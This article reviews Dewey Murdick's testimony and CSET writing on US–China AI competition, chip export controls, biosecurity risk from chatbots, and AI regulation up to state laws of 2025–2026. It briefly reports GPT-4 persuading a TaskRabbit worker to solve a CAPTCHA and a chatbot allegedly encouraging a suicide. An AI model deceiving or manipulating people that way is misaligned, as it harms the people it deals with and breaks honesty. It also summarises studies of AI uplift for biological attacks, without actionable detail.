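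Export controls were the most important case, but until 2022 they affected very little of America's trade with China. Senator Susan Collins said at the intelligence hearing that, of $107 billion in exports to China in 2019, all but $500 million were exempt or needed no licence. Nikakhtar added that in about 2018 or 2019 the government had granted or returned without a decision 99.1% of licence applications. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration announced restrictions on sending China advanced semiconductors and the equipment to make them.

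Murdick did not oppose these controls, but he asked whether they might discourage American companies from developing the most advanced chips, and whether anyone knew if they had slowed China down. Chip companies fund new designs partly with profits from earlier ones, so losing a large market leaves them with less to spend. Their former customers may also buy from a competitor, which can use the revenue to catch up. Nikakhtar, by contrast, had told the senators that companies could regain any lost sales by investing at home and in allied countries.

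Murdick cited the satellite industry as a precedent. He told the House committee that after the United States restricted dealings with China, the American share of the market fell, while Japanese and European companies gained ground by developing satellites without American parts covered by arms-export rules (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). His written testimony places the episode in the 1980s, but he seems to have meant the rules of 1999, when Congress required commercial satellites to be treated as munitions. Congress did not let the government relax those rules until 2013, giving foreign competitors well over a decade to establish themselves.

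Advanced chips are harder to replace than satellites were. The machines that print the finest circuits come from a single Dutch company, ASML, so a few governments acting together can block most alternatives. Murdick told the House committee that export controls would work only if allies joined in. The satellite case is therefore a better argument against acting alone than against controls in general.

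Murdick wanted the government to check three things after imposing a control: whether it was cutting off the rival's access, whether it was hurting American companies, and whether it was leading to workarounds that slowed AI innovation as a whole. He compared the competition with China to grappling, in which neither side can hold a position for long. He expected China to respond to every move, so a control that worked in its first year might do little in its third.

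In July 2023 the leaders of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked for tighter export controls because Chinese companies had already found ways around the existing ones, according to WisPolitics' *Administration must strengthen export controls to maintain technological edge over Chinese military* (2023). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed a slower chip, the H800, that it could legally sell to China. The US government banned those sales in October 2023, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had already bought enough H800s to train its V3 model.

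Even with good data, Murdick's question would have been hard to answer, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have done with unlimited American chips. By 2026 China's best AI chips were still much less capable than America's, which suggests that the controls held back its hardware, but its best AI models were only some months behind. Whether the policy looks like a success can therefore depend on whether one compares chips or models.

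### Did China want language models?

Murdick told both chambers in 2023 that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, did not seem to be a priority for China. He inferred this from the Chinese Communist Party's insistence on controlling what people can read. Language models are unpredictable, and one might produce text about the Tiananmen Square massacre or compare Xi Jinping to Winnie the Pooh. He expected the Party to restrict them and focus on technologies that increase its control, such as facial recognition and military command systems.

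In June he said only that *deploying* such models did not appear to be a priority. He went further in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023), telling a Senate subcommittee on 19 September that advances in language models might matter less to competition with China than people thought. Evidence against his view was already emerging. China's rules for public chatbots had taken effect in August, and by the end of that month Baidu and several other companies had opened their chatbots to the public with official approval.

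In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and let anyone download its trained parameters for free. The next month Xi invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with leading businesspeople. Chinese companies have since become the main source of strong models released this way, known as open-weight models. These companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen).

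Murdick was right that the Party cared about control and that the models were unpredictable. But he wrongly assumed, without saying so, that nobody could make such a model obedient enough for the Party to tolerate. Chinese developers trained their models to avoid forbidden subjects and added filters, and DeepSeek's app refused to discuss Tiananmen Square. The censorship was imperfect but evidently good enough for the Party. Murdick also gave too much weight to the leadership's priorities. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which did not need the Party to make language models a top priority before it built one.

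The mistake mattered because the judgement was one of the reasons Murdick gave to reassure Congress that it could regulate AI without letting China take the lead. Another of his forecasts from the same House hearing has held up much better. He called China a peer innovator, "never far ahead and never far behind either", which fairly describes its language models in late 2026.

In June 2021 a government-backed institute in Beijing had already announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The announcement was public evidence against his reading of the Party's interests, and the kind of evidence his monitoring agency was supposed to collect.

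## Views on AI risk and regulation

Murdick did not think competition with China was a reason to leave AI unregulated. On 19 September 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats which dangers he considered most pressing and what Congress could do about them.

### Three questions for ranking threats

Officials receive more warnings about new technologies than they can act on. In his written testimony, Murdick suggested three questions for sorting them:

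1. Does the technology exist now, or will it soon, and how much does it matter for security, the economy and society?
2. Does the government have the plans, legal authorities and tools to deal with it? If not, what could it easily update?
3. Can it adapt those plans when circumstances change, and will it have the information to know when?

AI-aided crime was urgent under the first question because AI could already help a terrorist study a target, a meth producer buy ingredients without alerting the police, or a human trafficker write a more convincing pitch to victims. Murdick also said that AI could make it easier for novice criminals to set fires or steal cars, according to the hearing's transcript, *Advanced Technology* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2023).

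Murdick gave less priority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, because he found the threat "more nebulous". He said "I think we got some time there" about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He told the senators that superintelligent systems did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build them. He wanted research, as well as monitoring that would give warning if this changed.

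Murdick reasoned differently about quantum computers than about superintelligence. A machine able to break modern encryption might be decades away, but he wanted the government to start replacing its encryption at once because the work would take years. By that logic, how soon a threat might arrive matters less than whether there is enough time to prepare, and superintelligence may have deserved more urgency than he gave it. One difference is that cryptographers already had replacements to install, while nobody had a proven way to make a superintelligent system safe. That difference supports doing research before writing detailed rules, though it doesn't show that there was plenty of time. Murdick did tell the subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, that safe AI needed sustained federal funding.

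He also expected the next generation of AI to answer people's prompts helpfully, without the independence of AI in films, though he warned that such forecasts were unreliable. As of late 2026, AI agents working with little supervision often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are still far less independent than AI in films, but independent action became a practical concern sooner than his testimony implied.

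### Chatbots, pandemics and mail-order DNA

The most disputed part of his testimony concerned biological weapons. Earlier that year, researchers at MIT had asked students without scientific training to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested candidate pathogens and told the students about DNA suppliers that were unlikely to check orders. Murdick thought that coverage of this exercise might exaggerate the threat. He argued as follows:

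1. The scientific information is already online, and anyone can learn basic laboratory techniques from YouTube or a high-school kit.
2. A chatbot therefore makes the information more convenient to use but doesn't give an attacker much that is new.
3. An attacker also needs physical materials, such as custom DNA, which companies make to order and send by mail.
4. American law did not require those companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Guidance from 2010 was voluntary.
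5. Congress should therefore make screening compulsory, and should not restrict open scientific learning.

Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND who testified beside him, rejected the second step. He said that existing AI could already help non-state actors plan and carry out a biological attack, and that information had been the last barrier. A nuclear bomb still requires fissile material, but for a pandemic "all of our cells are the factories". Alstott wanted compulsory screening too, along with government checks on AI models. The third witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that screening relies mainly on lists of known pathogens, and that AI might help someone create one that isn't listed.

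Murdick's argument about chatbots was the stronger one at the time. At the hearing, Alstott mentioned an experiment RAND was running, in which teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. In January 2024, RAND reported no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

The models then improved, especially at giving the practical advice that published protocols leave out. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) asks hard questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. Anthropic ran its own planning trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants with the model averaged 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help a novice, so it released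 it with stricter safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous biological answers. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence of such a risk.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

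The trial supports Murdick's view that physical work is a serious barrier, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models. But so few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. It also provides little evidence about people with some training, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

His complaint about DNA suppliers has held up well. In a test that MIT researchers ran with the FBI's knowledge, 36 of 38 suppliers sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to make screening compulsory,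 but Congress does not seem to have passed it.

Allen's worry also proved justified. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After suppliers patched the software, it caught most of the redesigned proteins, but not all.

Step 5 was a good recommendation whether or not one accepts step 2. But Murdick was wrong to treat barriers to knowledge and barriers to materials almost as alternatives when he said that chatbots should not be the primary concern. An attacker needs both knowledge and materials, so making either harder to get reduces the risk, and neither barrier is reliable enough on its own.

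### Learning when to trust a machine

Much of the harm that worried Murdick would come from ordinary people using AI badly. In June 2023, he proposed a remedy to the House science committee that he called "balanced trust", which means relying on an AI system when it is reliable and not when it isn't.

People can trust an AI system too much, like a driver who follows a GPS into a lake, or too little, and so miss out on large gains in productivity. Murdick added the danger that a system might manipulate its user. He mentioned GPT-4, which had persuaded a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out software), and a chatbot that had allegedly encouraged a Belgian man's suicide.

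He thought good design, testing and a great deal of practice would help. When Yadira Caraveo, a representative and physician, asked how patients and doctors could have confidence in medical AI, he drew a comparison with the armed forces, where soldiers train together until they know what a teammate will and won't do. Doctors, he said, could spend similar hours with an AI system (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing record). At the Senate hearing he suggested that users of some models might need a licence, as drivers do, to show that they had learned when to believe the system.

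At the same hearing, Senator Mitt Romney mentioned a new experiment with the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with AI had mostly produced better work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), which reports the experiment, also describes a task that the researchers designed to be just beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without AI got it right about 84% of the time, those with AI 70%, and those with AI and a short training in how to use it 60%.

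This does not refute Murdick, because the training taught them to write better prompts and not when to doubt the answers. But it suggests that a general course in AI literacy could leave people more confident without making them more careful. His military comparison has a further problem, because an AI model is often replaced every few months by one with different strengths and weaknesses, and a soldier's teammate is not.

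### Old laws first, perhaps a new agency

In the short term, Murdick mostly wanted information about AI. He wanted companies to report cases where it had caused harm, some voluntarily and some because the law required it. The government would examine the data and models behind important applications, such as algorithms that inform criminal sentences, and encourage a profession of outside auditors and "red teams", who attack a system to find its flaws.

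For the longer term, Murdick wanted to change how companies release software. Food, drugs and financial products face far more checks before they reach the public than software does. He described a range from the software industry's current practice to something like clinical trials, and told the House committee that "right now we're at one extreme end". He did not say where on that range AI belonged, which is hard to decide because a spelling checker and a diagnostic tool don't need the same tests.

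He also objected to licence agreements in which users give up any claim against the company. At the Senate hearing he said liability appealed to him because Congress cannot respond to every problem, but changing who pays for harm would empower many other people to act. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test its product. Liability works less well when victims can't prove that an AI system caused the damage, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

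Murdick wanted enforcement to begin with the legal powers that agencies already have. The Federal Aviation Administration knows about aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration about medical devices, and a new AI regulator would take years to learn as much. He proposed cataloguing these powers and then making small adjustments where they fell short. To his knowledge, nobody had completed such a catalogue.

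Alstott agreed that existing agencies could in principle handle most uses of AI, but he saw an important exception because no agency was clearly responsible for stopping the release of a model likely to get millions of people killed. Allen thought the existing system suited AI built for one purpose, such as recognising vehicles in satellite images, but often not a chatbot that gives medical and financial advice and will also discuss nuclear submarine design.

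Murdick partly accepted this. He said that Congress might need a semi-independent agency to fill the gaps between regulators, check how they used and oversaw AI, and direct people with problems to the right office. But he did not know whether fees for licensing systems or certifying companies should pay for it, how long it would take to set up, or how to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. Capture is a particular danger in AI because officials depend on the companies to explain the technology.

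Murdick told the senators that, in his experience, giving a new government organisation too much money at the start leads to mistakes, but giving it too little and never increasing the amount is also a problem. He therefore suggested releasing the agency's money in stages as it reached clear milestones.

Murdick wanted the United States to settle its own rules before joining an international regulator, partly to keep the decisions under democratic control. He also expected a respected American approach to give the country influence abroad. That influence depended on Congress acting fairly quickly. Congress did not, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024.

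### Matheny's different starting point

Matheny, CSET's founder, testified beside Murdick at the House hearing. Both wanted outside testing and better standards, but Matheny was mainly concerned with the largest models, whatever people used them for. He recommended risk assessments before companies trained such models and safety tests before they released them. He wanted to require companies to report very large computing clusters and training runs, for example those using more than 10^26 operations, and to require cloud providers with federal contracts to check who their customers were. He also wanted research into controls built into AI chips.

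The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, asked Matheny whether regulating particular uses would be better. Matheny replied that with the most worrying models, the government might not know enough in advance to list them. This is the main difficulty with Murdick's approach. A transport regulator can set standards for a self-driving car because it knows what the car is for, but a general model may cause harm that no regulator has anticipated.

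Matheny's approach also has a weakness, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A small model specialised in biology may be dangerous, while a large model may be harmless. Murdick proposed no compute threshold, consistent with CSET's doubts about compute as a policy tool.

### Spacecraft and snakes

Soon after the Senate hearing, Murdick described two approaches to oversight in a CSET post on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems at the time.

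The "space exploration" model treats each new AI system like a spacecraft leaving for unknown territory. Its developer registers it before or during training, because important discoveries often come before there is a product. The developer then regularly reports how people are using the system and any new abilities it has shown. If a new ability meets set criteria for risk, the government can require an independent audit. The aim is to learn as much as possible without shutting out open-source developers or leaving the field to rich companies.

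The "snake-filled garden" model assumes that some of an AI system's abilities are harmful. Testers first run a standard set of checks for known risky uses, such as money laundering or medical diagnosis. Automated checks are cheap but miss some dangers, so people must also search for unknown ones, which costs more and might need a public subsidy. Developers have to report a harmful new ability but perhaps not a harmless one. If the danger is serious enough, the system is taken off the market.

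Murdick noted that the two models can be combined. A regulator could use registration to learn which systems exist, then search them for dangerous abilities, as in the garden model. The garden model has two problems, and Murdick acknowledged the first. He thought some open-source models would have to be withdrawn but did not know how to do it. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so for open-source models the search has to come before release. The second problem is that many abilities have both helpful and harmful uses. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them.

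### After the Chevron ruling

Murdick preferred to rely on existing authorities, which a court ruling soon made harder. Since 1984, under the Chevron precedent, courts had generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overturned Chevron on 28 June 2024, as Brookings' *As technology races forward the ability to deal with it races in reverse* recounts. Judges now decide for themselves what such laws mean.

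Two weeks later, Murdick and Owen Daniels, a fellow at CSET, responded in *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers' efforts to regulate AI* (2024). They still advised agencies to use their existing powers before seeking new regulations, but acknowledged that the ruling would raise questions about what those powers were. The difficulty is greater than they made it sound, because courts used to defer to agencies on just this kind of question, how an old law applies to a technology its drafters never imagined. A ban on deceiving customers clearly covers a company that deceives them with a chatbot, but it is much less clear that a law on medical devices covers a general model that also answers medical questions.

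Still, the ruling may have changed less than they feared. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* points out that the Supreme Court had not relied on the doctrine to decide a case since 2016, and that the ruling left earlier decisions in place.

Murdick and Daniels wanted compulsory incident reporting, supplemented by reports from volunteers and ordinary citizens. Because companies have an obvious reason to hide their failures, they also proposed a phased amnesty for companies that reported themselves. American aviation has long had a similar system, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can often avoid a penalty. In AI, the amnesty could conflict with Murdick's wish for more liability. Unless the reports were confidential or the amnesty covered lawsuits, a company that reported an accident would be giving evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it. Compulsory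 reporting across the industry would probably also have needed a new law, which the approach of using existing authorities was meant to avoid.

The article drew on *Enabling Principles for AI Governance*, a longer brief that Daniels and Murdick (2024) published the same month. The brief sets out three principles: know the risks and harms, prepare people to use AI well, and keep policy adaptable. CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Enabling Principles for AI Governance"* says that AI systems differ too much for one set of rules to suit them all. It therefore recommends that regulators start on today's problems, even if they have to revise their first rules regularly, and build up "muscle memory" for more advanced systems.

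In 2023, Murdick hoped this would give common ground to people worried about present harms and people worried about human extinction. Practice helps with some things, such as hiring experts and learning what to ask companies. But learning from incidents means waiting for them to happen, and it works only if the damage is small enough to learn from. With a pandemic or a system beyond human control, the first incident could be the catastrophe, which is why Matheny and Alstott put more weight on checks before release.

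### What the states enacted

Congress did not set up the system of registration, reporting and audits that Murdick had described, but three states have since passed laws that include parts of it. California's governor signed one of them, SB 53, in September 2025, the month Murdick stopped leading CSET. Nothing indicates that legislators took these ideas from him, and others had also proposed them.

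SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report, and the state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York registers companies, whereas Murdick wanted developers to register each frontier model, ideally before training finished.

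Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Murdick's audits would have depended on what a model was found to be able to do. An annual audit is harder to avoid, but several new models may come out between audits.

California also lets members of the public report incidents, much as Murdick and Daniels had suggested. However, its definition of a critical incident centres on catastrophic harm, stolen models and loss of control. It would not cover an unfair sentencing algorithm or most of the crimes that Murdick told the Senate were urgent. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the figure Matheny had given the House committee in 2023.
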